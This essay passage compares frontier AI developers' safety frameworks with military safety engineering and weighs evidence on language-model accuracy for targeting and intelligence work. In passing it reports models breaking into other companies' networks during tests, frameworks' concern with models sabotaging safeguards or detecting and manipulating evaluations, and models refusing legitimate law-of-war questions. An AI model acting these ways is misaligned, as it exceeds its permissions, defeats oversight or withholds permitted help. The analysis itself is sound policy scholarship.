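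Khlaaf criticized the change in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and called the move "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The public record neither proves nor refutes her claim about motive. The old policy had not kept Anthropic out of defense work, since Claude reached secret networks 15 months before the rewrite. It is easier to check her other complaint, that Anthropic had concentrated since its first safety policy on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from existing technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. The 2025 and 2026 versions both fit that description, so even a company that had fully kept the old promise would not have had to show the Pentagon that Claude reads satellite images correctly.

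### Military use in the three texts

None of the three companies sets a threshold for how often a model may be wrong, for its use in choosing targets, or for harm that an authorized military user causes with it, because their frameworks are limited to much larger risks. Anthropic's policy is a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", which generally means existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Google DeepMind's framework covers "possible severe risks", and OpenAI's minimum for casualties is in the thousands. By comparison, MIL-STD-882E puts a single death, or a loss of $10 million, in its worst category. OpenAI's financial minimum is more than 10,000 times as high, and a mistaken strike that killed 50 people in a market would fall far below its minimum for casualties.

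Some passages in the frameworks come close to addressing military use. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that are trusted with sensitive assets and could sabotage them in a way that raises the odds of a global catastrophe, which it expects may one day apply to systems inside governments. It names weapons development among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power, but for now it tests only for automated AI research. OpenAI mentions the hacking of military systems as a danger. It also lists training for "reliable answers" among possible safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' intentions, but doesn't say how reliable the answers should be. Under these rules, Anthropic's safety staff might be concerned about a model that deliberately hid enemy missiles from analysts, but not about one that overlooked them because the photographs were blurred.

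The companies' idea of misuse also leaves out military customers. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and allows that small, private deployments may be much less risky than public ones. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, meaning evidence that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous answers. These measures make sense against terrorists, but they don't stop a trusted army from acting on a wrong answer. The crew of the anti-drone gun at the air base is trusted, for example, and the helicopter is still in danger.

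The tests have the same limitation, because they measure what a model can do at its best. A model that produces a workable nerve agent recipe in one attempt out of ten counts as dangerous under a safety framework, since a patient attacker needs only one success, but a model that identified the right building at that rate would be useless for targeting. Intelligence analysts need to know how often a model is right in ordinary use, and they can't learn that from its highest score.

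Less capable models also pass more easily. Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for deployment if the model reaches none of its capability levels, because the model then lacks the abilities that severe harm would require. That inference is reasonable for bioweapons, but a model that can't help a terrorist may also be unable to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

The rules on changes to a model raise a similar problem. Under OpenAI's framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless its capabilities have grown significantly. Fine-tuning on classified data could change which mistakes a model makes without making it more dangerous in a terrorist's hands. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms or mission change substantially. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover publicly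 deployed models and certain models in internal use. It is unclear from the policy whether Claude Gov, which only government agencies can use, belongs to either group.

### How the frameworks score as risk management

A framework can be good at managing catastrophic risk without covering military accuracy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how well twelve frameworks manage risk. The researchers, from SaferAI, turned practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored every company on every criterion and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

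Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that many of the gaps are a matter of choice. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also note that the scores involve judgment and measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. Since the scoring, Anthropic has rewritten its framework, in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has revised its own.

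A company gets full marks for risk tolerance only if it states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent, often because their limits rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives severity in numbers but no probability. The system safety standard MIL-STD-882E requires both, as well as a denominator for the probability. The newer texts still fall short of this. Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains figures, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but these measure what AI can do. In the log announcing its Risk Reports, Anthropic promised that they would "quantify risk", but its policy does not require it to give a number.

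Assurance was weak too. If a company cannot contain a dangerous model, the researchers expect it to produce positive evidence that the model is safe. For the risk of losing control of AI, most companies instead described open research questions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer fills that role, scored 75 percent. Under all three frameworks the developer accepts the risk, rather than a government official as in the Pentagon's process.

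### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker wrote *Mind the Gap* in October 2024 to shift the debate from hypothetical weapons of mass destruction to the intelligence and targeting work that militaries already do with AI, where mistakes can kill civilians or escalate a conflict. They argue that rules aimed at the hypothetical danger, such as special requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, do little to prevent these mistakes.

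Their second argument is that selling or releasing commercial models spreads a military ability to adversaries. Companies train these models on huge collections of text that include personal information, and nobody has a reliable way to stop that information from helping with surveillance and targeting. Their third argument is that armies that adopt such models also import the models' weaknesses. An enemy could, for instance, plant misleading text on websites that a developer later uses for training. Their proposal to separate military systems and personal data from commercial models responds to both concerns.

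The frameworks' texts support the claim about focus. Developers have revised their lists of dangers since 2024, and the current versions cover cyberattacks, automated research, manipulation and sabotage by AI, but still not targeting. It is harder to show that the focus on bioweapons caused the neglect of military uses. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and Britain issued its rules for military AI in November 2024, so governments did not ignore the subject in those years. Public attention has also shifted toward military uses since the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

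The argument about personal data is the weakest of the three. A model may repeat someone's address from its training text, but a targeting cell needs to know where a person is today, and it learns that from phones, cameras and drones. A model that has memorized no personal data can still summarize intercepted messages and match names across files that a user supplies. If most of the military value comes from these tasks, removing personal data from training would barely slow the spread of the ability. The worry about proliferation would remain, and it would apply to almost any capable model.

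### Who answers for accuracy

Developers can reply that critics fault the frameworks for missing harms they weren't designed to cover. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention. It leaves lesser harms to refusal training, filters and monitoring. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind likewise relies on its other safety practices for harms outside its framework.

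There is good reason to treat catastrophes separately. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, which is a poor strategy if the first accident could be a pandemic. A targeting error is terrible, but if someone finds out about it, investigators can study it and engineers can correct the cause. The frameworks also address the risk that models will detect and manipulate tests, which Anthropic warns they may increasingly be able to do. Military testers have rarely had to consider this problem, because equipment such as a transponder interlock works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

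This division of labor is defensible if the other parties do their share. Usage policies mostly concern forbidden purposes, so a customer can obey every clause and still bomb the wrong house on a model's advice. The laws that refer to the frameworks don't fill this gap either. Under California's SB 53, according to Stelling and colleagues, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the state can't use that provision to enforce accuracy if the framework doesn't require it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The law of war does require commanders to take precautions, but a commander can't work out a model's error rate in the middle of an operation.

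The remaining testing is formally the Pentagon's responsibility, since it chooses the task and runs the software, but the requirements have gaps for a model that only advises. MIL-STD-882E applies only where a contract calls for it, and Directive 3000.09 may not cover such a model at all. If a program office does not treat a wrong recommendation as a hazard, there may be no requirement to measure how often one occurs.

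A program office knows its task, but even a diligent one would need help from the developer, which knows how it trained the model and when it will change the model. None of the three frameworks requires the developer to give customers error rates for their specific task. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with a policy that has no accuracy requirement.

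## The charge that safety terms have been redefined

Khlaaf and Myers West think buyers may not know that a framework leaves out accuracy, because AI developers describe their work in words that safety engineers already use for something else. In their April 2025 paper, they call this "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have replaced the engineers' definitions with vaguer ones, and that military systems will have to meet a lower standard as a result. Khlaaf, a former systems safety engineer at OpenAI, has worked with both vocabularies. In 2022 she co-wrote a method of hazard analysis for language models that write computer code.

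Set out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. When engineers call a defense system safe, they mean safe for a stated use, against known hazards, to a threshold that someone has put in numbers.
2. The safety claims in AI developers' frameworks have no such use, hazards or numbers.
3. Developers still use the engineers' words, above all "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming", which signals that their models comply with military practice.
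4. Officials responsible for risk may believe the signal and approve systems that are unfit for the job.
5. Since no public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, the developers end up deciding it.

Anyone can check the claims about wording against published documents. It is harder to show that the wording misleads officials, because that requires evidence of what they believed. The claim about who decides could be true even if no official misread anything, since a company can gain influence over a decision by being the only party with the relevant information.

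### What the words mean to each side

In AI research, "safety" often refers to alignment, meaning how well a model pursues the aims and follows the limits its developers intend. It can also refer to keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Engineers ask whether a system could hurt anyone, including when it does what its designers wanted. A translation model can follow every instruction and still mistranslate a remark about a wedding as one about an attack.

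Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that nobody can assess safety in general. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a type of aircraft by checking one design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and it has no certificate for vehicles in general. Companies sell foundation models for almost any task, so the critics conclude that general benchmarks, such as puzzle-solving tests, can't establish that a model is fit to find targets.

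Somebody has to set the acceptable level of risk before engineers write a safety case. According to the critics, Google DeepMind reversed this order. In its framework, the company derived the "robustness target" for its safeguards, meaning how well they should withstand attack, from a safety case, so the standard came from the argument it should have been used to judge. The company also listed safety cases among its measures for reducing risk, although a safety case is an argument about risk and doesn't reduce it.

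In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wanted a case showing that its models would not attempt "to strategically undermine our safety measures or cause large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West object that the company gave no numbers and did not specify what "undermine" or "catastrophe" meant. A tester would know how to disprove an engineer's claim that an interlock fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, but nobody could disprove Anthropic's claim that way.

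The critics do not object to the format of safety cases, which sets out claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers use the same structure for matters other than safety and call the result an assurance case. Some AI researchers worry that people who write safety cases look only for favorable evidence. The critics reply that engineers already deal with this by recording "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might fail.

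Part of this criticism is now out of date. Anthropic had already revised its 2023 text when the paper appeared. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework puts the safety case before the decision to accept the remaining risk, which is closer to the order engineers follow. Even the older wording described something engineers do. They also use the setting to determine how reliable a safeguard has to be, but they call that step risk analysis and finish it before they write the safety case. Google DeepMind's limit still has no number, however, and the company that writes the safety case also decides whether to accept the risk.

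"Red-teaming" has changed its meaning more than once. It began in military exercises, where a red team played the enemy. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organization to see whether the staff notice and respond. AI developers use the word for trying to get harmful output from a model and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think military testers need stress-testing, also called boundary testing, in which they feed a system unusual inputs to find unexpected failures.

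Suppose a language model summarizes radio traffic for the crew of an anti-drone gun at an air base. A red team might spend a week trying to make the model explain how to build a bomb. If it refuses every time, the team will report that the model's safeguards work, but the crew will have learned nothing about the accuracy of its summaries. Stress-testers would give the model static, overlapping voices, a rare dialect and a pilot with an outdated call sign, then count how often its summaries identified a friendly helicopter as hostile. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. The methods overlap when an enemy deliberately feeds the model misleading messages, and in that case the developers' experience with attacks is useful to an army.

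### How exact military safety claims are

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that military engineers tie a safety claim to a use and to particular hazards, but they overstate how often the claim includes a firm number. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers who lack data may describe a probability in words, and an executive may accept even a High risk. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate.

The paper's numerical example, the Safety Integrity Level, comes from civilian industry. It is not quite a risk threshold, because engineers choose the level after someone has decided how much risk to tolerate.

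An executive who accepts a High risk has a document that identifies the hazard and states how bad the accident would be and roughly how likely it is. None of the frontier safety frameworks contains anything comparable for a military task.

The critics also reject the idea that a model is safe enough if it performs as well as the average person. They argue that safety analysis is about the harm a system causes while it does its job, and that models fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This position is hard to maintain for targeting, because a commander who turns down the model will go back to relying on analysts, whose mistakes also kill people. A better reason not to rely on the comparison alone is that different analysts make partly independent mistakes, while a model that every unit uses can repeat the same mistake everywhere on the same day.

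### Starr and the right to accept a risk

The claim that developers have taken over a public decision rests on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later in commercial nuclear power who helped found the quantitative study of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West chose him partly because nobody could accuse him of being soft on defense. He worked during the arms race with the Soviet Union and thought President Truman was right to use the atomic bomb against Japan.

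Starr's approach separates measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Risk tolerance, the amount of risk a person or society is willing to bear, determines the risk threshold.

Starr also described two ways of valuing harm. In what he called an individual value system, each further day of disability counts as more harm than the last. If the first day counts as one unit of harm, the second as two, and so on, one person disabled for a year accounts for 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 units, whereas 365 people disabled for one day each account for 365 units in total. In a societal system, harm adds up across the population, so both cases come to 365 units.

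Engineers today use these terms somewhat differently. Individual risk is one person's chance of death per year, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. If 10,000 people live near a base and each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year from its activities, that could mean, on average, one death every ten years or one disaster every 100,000 years that kills all of them. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but the societal risk is very different. The frontier safety frameworks deal almost entirely with societal risk, so they hardly account for a family killed when the wrong house is targeted.

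As Khlaaf and Myers West interpret him, Starr thought that democratic governments use a mixture of the two value systems, while autocratic governments and military organizations give too much weight to the societal one. He believed that experts in a democracy should only measure the risk. Engineers can estimate how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent, for example, but they have no special knowledge of how much time drivers should give up to prevent them. Starr saw experts making such decisions themselves as a sign of autocracy. The critics think AI developers now do the same when they estimate how dangerous their models are and also decide how much danger is acceptable.

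The paper mentions in a footnote that Starr himself proposed limits for nuclear power plants, with a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He only recommended these limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, issued trial safety goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986. But Starr's method for finding out what people accept involved little democratic debate. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) distinguishes between surveying people about risk and inferring their preferences from recorded statistics. Starr used statistics to work out what risks people had already put up with in return for what benefits, though some of them may never have had a chance to refuse.

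Starr's ideal fits the armed forces even less well. Designated officials accept a weapon's risk, the public rarely learns what they signed, and people living near the battlefield have no say. Setting thresholds through public debate, as Khlaaf and Myers West want for AI, would therefore reform military practice rather than return to it. But their objection to developers doesn't depend on that reform. A president can dismiss Pentagon officials and Congress can call them to testify about their decisions, while company executives answer to a board and earn money from the sale.

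### Whether the wording misled anyone

Khlaaf and Myers West write that misused terms "can mislead" the officials responsible for risk, who may then approve systems with only a "veneer of safety". This prediction is plausible, but they give no example of an official who made this mistake. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, reports no such case either, although the government redacted many of the pages.

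The developers don't present their frameworks as military certification, but they do use safety as a selling point in defense work. Anthropic's announcement of its Pentagon contract cited safety testing as a reason to choose Claude, which a purchasing officer could easily have read as a claim that Claude was fit for the work. Of the developers' public statements, this one best supports the charge that the word "safety" misleads.

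The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned in 2023 that commercial language models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, was also cautious about them that year.

The Pentagon may instead have adopted the developers' way of testing without anyone deceiving it. In 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defense. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the task force measured general capabilities rather than following the military's usual test process. Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, promised "rapid user-centric experimentation" and published few details about its testing methods. If the Pentagon did adopt the developers' approach, the damage comes from officials accepting the wrong kind of evidence, even if they understand what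 it is.

Purchasing rules may explain more than vocabulary does, because an official's understanding of the term "safety case" makes no difference if the contract doesn't require one. DefenseScoop's report on the four July 2025 awards notes that some contracts for experiments, research and development may not require testing or risk assessment. Khlaaf argued there that this program badly needed such checks anyway, and that published evaluations suggested the models would miss the usual thresholds for systems that support critical military work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the Pentagon has given priority to "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts that cut red tape. OpenAI's June 2025 award was one of these.

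### Developers as advisers on risk

Documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit do show that the Pentagon asked developers for advice on risk. Its July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provided for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The contracts describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", and the companies are expected to help the Pentagon understand the risks of upcoming models and avoid "strategic surprise". The companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies and take part in simulated crises. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

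Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies' claim to expertise was dubious. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, and she questioned whether such companies should help design safeguards. She said their forecasts had offered little evidence and had stressed risks that suited their own interests, such as an arms race or human extinction. She also said companies had a conflict of interest in reporting on the dangers of their own products, and called for independent assessment. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts. OpenAI said it would work with the Pentagon to ensure its tools are "deployed responsibly and safely", but that does not address her point about independence.

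The quoted language doesn't let a company accept a risk on the Pentagon's behalf. Under Starr's division of labor, forecasting is the experts' job, and nobody knows more about an unreleased model than the company training it, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask that company. But the passages The Intercept published give no comparable role to anyone without a stake in the answer. The Pentagon's own engineering guidance calls for reviewers without ties to the program that could sway them, which rules out a company with a contract worth up to $200 million.

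The forecasts also concern future models, so even excellent ones could leave out how often the current model misidentifies a vehicle. Other clauses may partly fill that gap, since the companies agreed to give briefings on model performance and could receive the Pentagon's benchmark datasets for military uses. The Intercept reports no results from the briefings or the datasets.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on the lesson of its dispute with Anthropic. He said that no single company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Khlaaf also worried about corporations making decisions in war that are the duty of states. But Michael wants the Pentagon to have the last word,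 while Khlaaf wants limits set through public debate and checked by outside assessors.

### "Safety" as an obstacle

Some of the most senior military leaders have attacked AI safety, which is not what one would expect if the developers' vocabulary had made them too trusting. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that the AI future would be won by building things, including reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They blame talk of alignment and speculative capabilities for separating the word "safety" from that work, which lets a politician treat safety as mere worrying.

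Hegseth went further in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas on January 12, 2026. He promised not to use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers to data sharing, contracting and other work that he was "blowing up".

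In his AI strategy memo, issued three days earlier, Hegseth called for soldiers to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He also called for the removal of "blockers", including test and evaluation and certification, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo doesn't name any safety standard, but MIL-STD-882E is a department standard, not a law, so the board could presumably waive it. If testers had to show again for each new model that one kind of error occurs less than 1 percent of the time, they would need about 300 error-free trials per task within those 30 days.

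Hegseth's list combines refusals, which limit what a model will do for a soldier, with tests, which show whether the model works. Khlaaf and Myers West had warned that people who dismiss one kind of safety would discard the other too, and this looks like a case of that. But the AI companies' vocabulary may not be the cause. In the same speech, Hegseth called the Pentagon's whole system for developing technology archaic and abolished three of its councils, so he might well have targeted testing even if nobody had ever used the phrase "AI safety".

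He also said he would judge models by whether they were "factually accurate, mission relevant" and free of ideological constraints. Mission accuracy is much closer to what the critics ask for than anything in the developers' frameworks. But the memo's measures cover "objectivity", how fast the Pentagon deploys AI, and how much people use it, and they include no error rate for any task.

Hegseth's memo bears directly on whether developers lulled the Pentagon. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so he evidently knew of a risk and accepted it. A commander may reasonably accept more risk when delay also leads to deaths, but Hegseth accepted it for every AI system at once, without specifying a hazard, a severity or a probability. He may have used "alignment" loosely to cover flaws of any kind. If he meant it in the developers' sense, he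 left ordinary mistakes out of his calculation, such as an obedient model misreading a photograph.

In *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking who said that the remark about fighting wars was aimed at Anthropic. Some people at the company feared that the military would trust its models before they were ready and make deadly mistakes, a familiar concern in safety engineering. An administration official told Albergotti that Anthropic went too far in wanting to control particular military uses. Both positions are coherent, because a supplier can have good reason to worry about reliability without having the right to decide the matter for the customer.

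Refusals can themselves be a reliability problem. The OpenAI contract document that The Intercept published describes national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it, although a government lawyer initially confirmed that the document was the signed version. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean a model with few or no safeguards. It could also describe a basic requirement for military work, since a model fails at its task if it refuses to translate an intercepted message because the message mentions killing. The released text doesn't specify which requests the model was meant to stop refusing.

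## How accurate the models are on military tasks

Hegseth said he wanted factually accurate models, but Khlaaf argues that the models the Pentagon is buying fall far short of the reliability that defense systems have long had to demonstrate. In a statement about Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon in early 2026, she wrote that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and is unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in its training data.

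Being wrong half the time would rule a system out of almost any safety-critical job. Even the lowest Safety Integrity Level starts at 90 percent. But her statement doesn't cite a test, and "accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose again that a language model summarizes radio traffic for the crew of the anti-drone gun. Testers could measure:

- Accuracy on hard factual questions: how often the model gives the right answer to a difficult question, such as the range of an obscure radar.
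- Guessing rate: how often the model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting ignorance, when it doesn't know the right one.
- Error rate on the task: how many of its radio summaries contain a mistake that matters, such as calling a friendly helicopter hostile.
- Failure rate of the whole system: how often the gun, its software and its crew together shoot at something they shouldn't.

Measures of a model's military knowledge, its accuracy on a specific task, and the harm its errors cause can differ widely. A model that knows little about radars may still summarize a radio message well, because it has the message to work from. A bad summary may do no harm if a transponder interlock blocks the shot.

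### Where the 50 percent comes from

On March 18, 2026, Khlaaf said in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* that an investigation two years earlier had found accuracy as low as 30 percent "in some situations" for Maven. She put the average for "these models" as low as 50 percent, which she compared to flipping a coin. In August, she gave a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 percent in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*.

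The investigation was probably Bloomberg's 2024 report on Maven. According to a summary of that report, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It was less accurate outside deserts, which dominated its training data. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the software's early detections in Somalia were wrong, although during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. All these results come from computer vision, while Khlaaf's statement was about generative AI.

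Khlaaf's 50 percent average most resembles the scores on AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) draws its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources and covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. In early March 2026, around the time of Khlaaf's statement, the best score it listed was 56 percent.

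If she had this test in mind, 50 percent was a fair description of the leading models and a generous one of the rest. But the test measures how many hard facts a model can recall, and none of its subject areas is military. An analyst who wants a summary of ten intercepted messages gives the model the messages, so it doesn't have to recall their contents. The score doesn't measure how often that summary will be wrong.

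The comparison with a coin flip is also misleading, because guessing is right half the time only when there are two possible answers. A program that picks the right vehicle type out of 20 half the time does ten times better than chance, though that is still far too inaccurate for aiming a missile.

### How often models guess

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the test, without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for it, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68 percent of them correctly. The leading models have therefore improved since Khlaaf's statement, even though the questions are harder.

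The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is a guessing rate. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it is the share to which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. The rate is 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent, both at maximum effort. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra means that it gave a wrong answer to 59 of every 100 questions it failed to answer correctly, not that it got 59 percent of the test wrong.

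A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65 percent of the questions right and 17 percent wrong, while Carbon got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. An intelligence analyst could reasonably prefer Carbon, because someone who gets no answer will look elsewhere, while a wrong answer may go straight into a report.

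Developers' own figures can differ widely from those of outside testers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI's launch post for the model gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, which the company changed to 2 percent the same afternoon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Both 2 percent and 51 percent can be correct, because the result depends on which questions testers choose and which total they divide by. If Artificial Analysis divided by all its questions, Opus's 50 percent would become 17 percent.

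### Tests on military material

Few public tests use military material. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. The researchers, from Virginia Tech, had Claude, GPT and Gemini models write the questions from official texts, then checked by hand that the texts supported the answers. Each question had three options, so random guessing would get about a third right.

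Average accuracy ranged from 81 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. The models did best on clear rules, such as when a crew may fire, and worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. In one question, a unit expects an attack to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the unit may attack only if it takes feasible precautions and the harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

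The researchers conclude that it is premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls. Their scores are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. A score of 95 percent means about 24 mistakes on questions with unambiguous answers, which would be poor for a legal adviser. But many of the models were small or old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The test is also easier than real military decisions, because commanders don't choose from three options, and at least one of the wrong options is easy to reject. In the question about the 15 civilians, it is that soldiers may kill civilians incidentally without restriction. Some questions have little to do with combat, such as one about an official's duty to answer an inquiry about a general's financial disclosure. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark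 leaves out uncertain sensor data, enemy deception and long-term planning, and that a high score doesn't show that a model is ready to act autonomously.

The researchers also counted refusals, meaning any response that did not choose one of the three options. Qwen 3 Next 80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused nine questions, or 1.7 percent, the most of any model. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six, and most models refused none. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to set off some models' safety filters. The researchers had removed violent wording from the questions, so real battlefield messages could cause more refusals.

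In a 2025 series of Air Force experiments called DASH, companies built AI tools in about two weeks, and military staff worked on the same planning problems. In the second experiment, on matching aircraft and weapons to targets, the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. A general told reporters that some of the AI plans would not have worked and that the mistakes were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

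The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* rated the software as accurate as people. It added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and at a 70 percent validity rate, 1,800 of every 6,000 would be invalid.

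The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that in the third experiment, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reported several reasons for caution. The organizers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had also reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could process it. Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

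Still, the experiment is some evidence against Khlaaf's claim that AI can't handle new situations. Both sides were new to the scenario and received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations. But the briefing was accurate, and no enemy fed the tools false data. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the tools were language models.

### The program that was "confidently wrong"

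Khlaaf told PBS that the Air Force once thought a targeting model was 90 percent accurate when it was only 25 percent accurate in practice. The figures come from December 2021 remarks by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had performed well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 percent confident in its answers.

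The 90 percent figure Simpson gave was the program's estimate of its own reliability. Defense One's headline makes it easy to mistake this for the success rate the Air Force had expected. A 2026 retelling in Air Force Times gets the 90 percent right but attributes the 25 percent to "real conditions", when Simpson was describing a test.

The correct version is more worrying in one way, because people can use a confidence score to decide which detections to check, and this program's score did not reflect its collapse in accuracy. A crew that trusted the score would expect about 100 wrong detections in 1,000 but get 750. However, the evidence is one general's approximate figure for one experimental program, with no number of trials given. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets.

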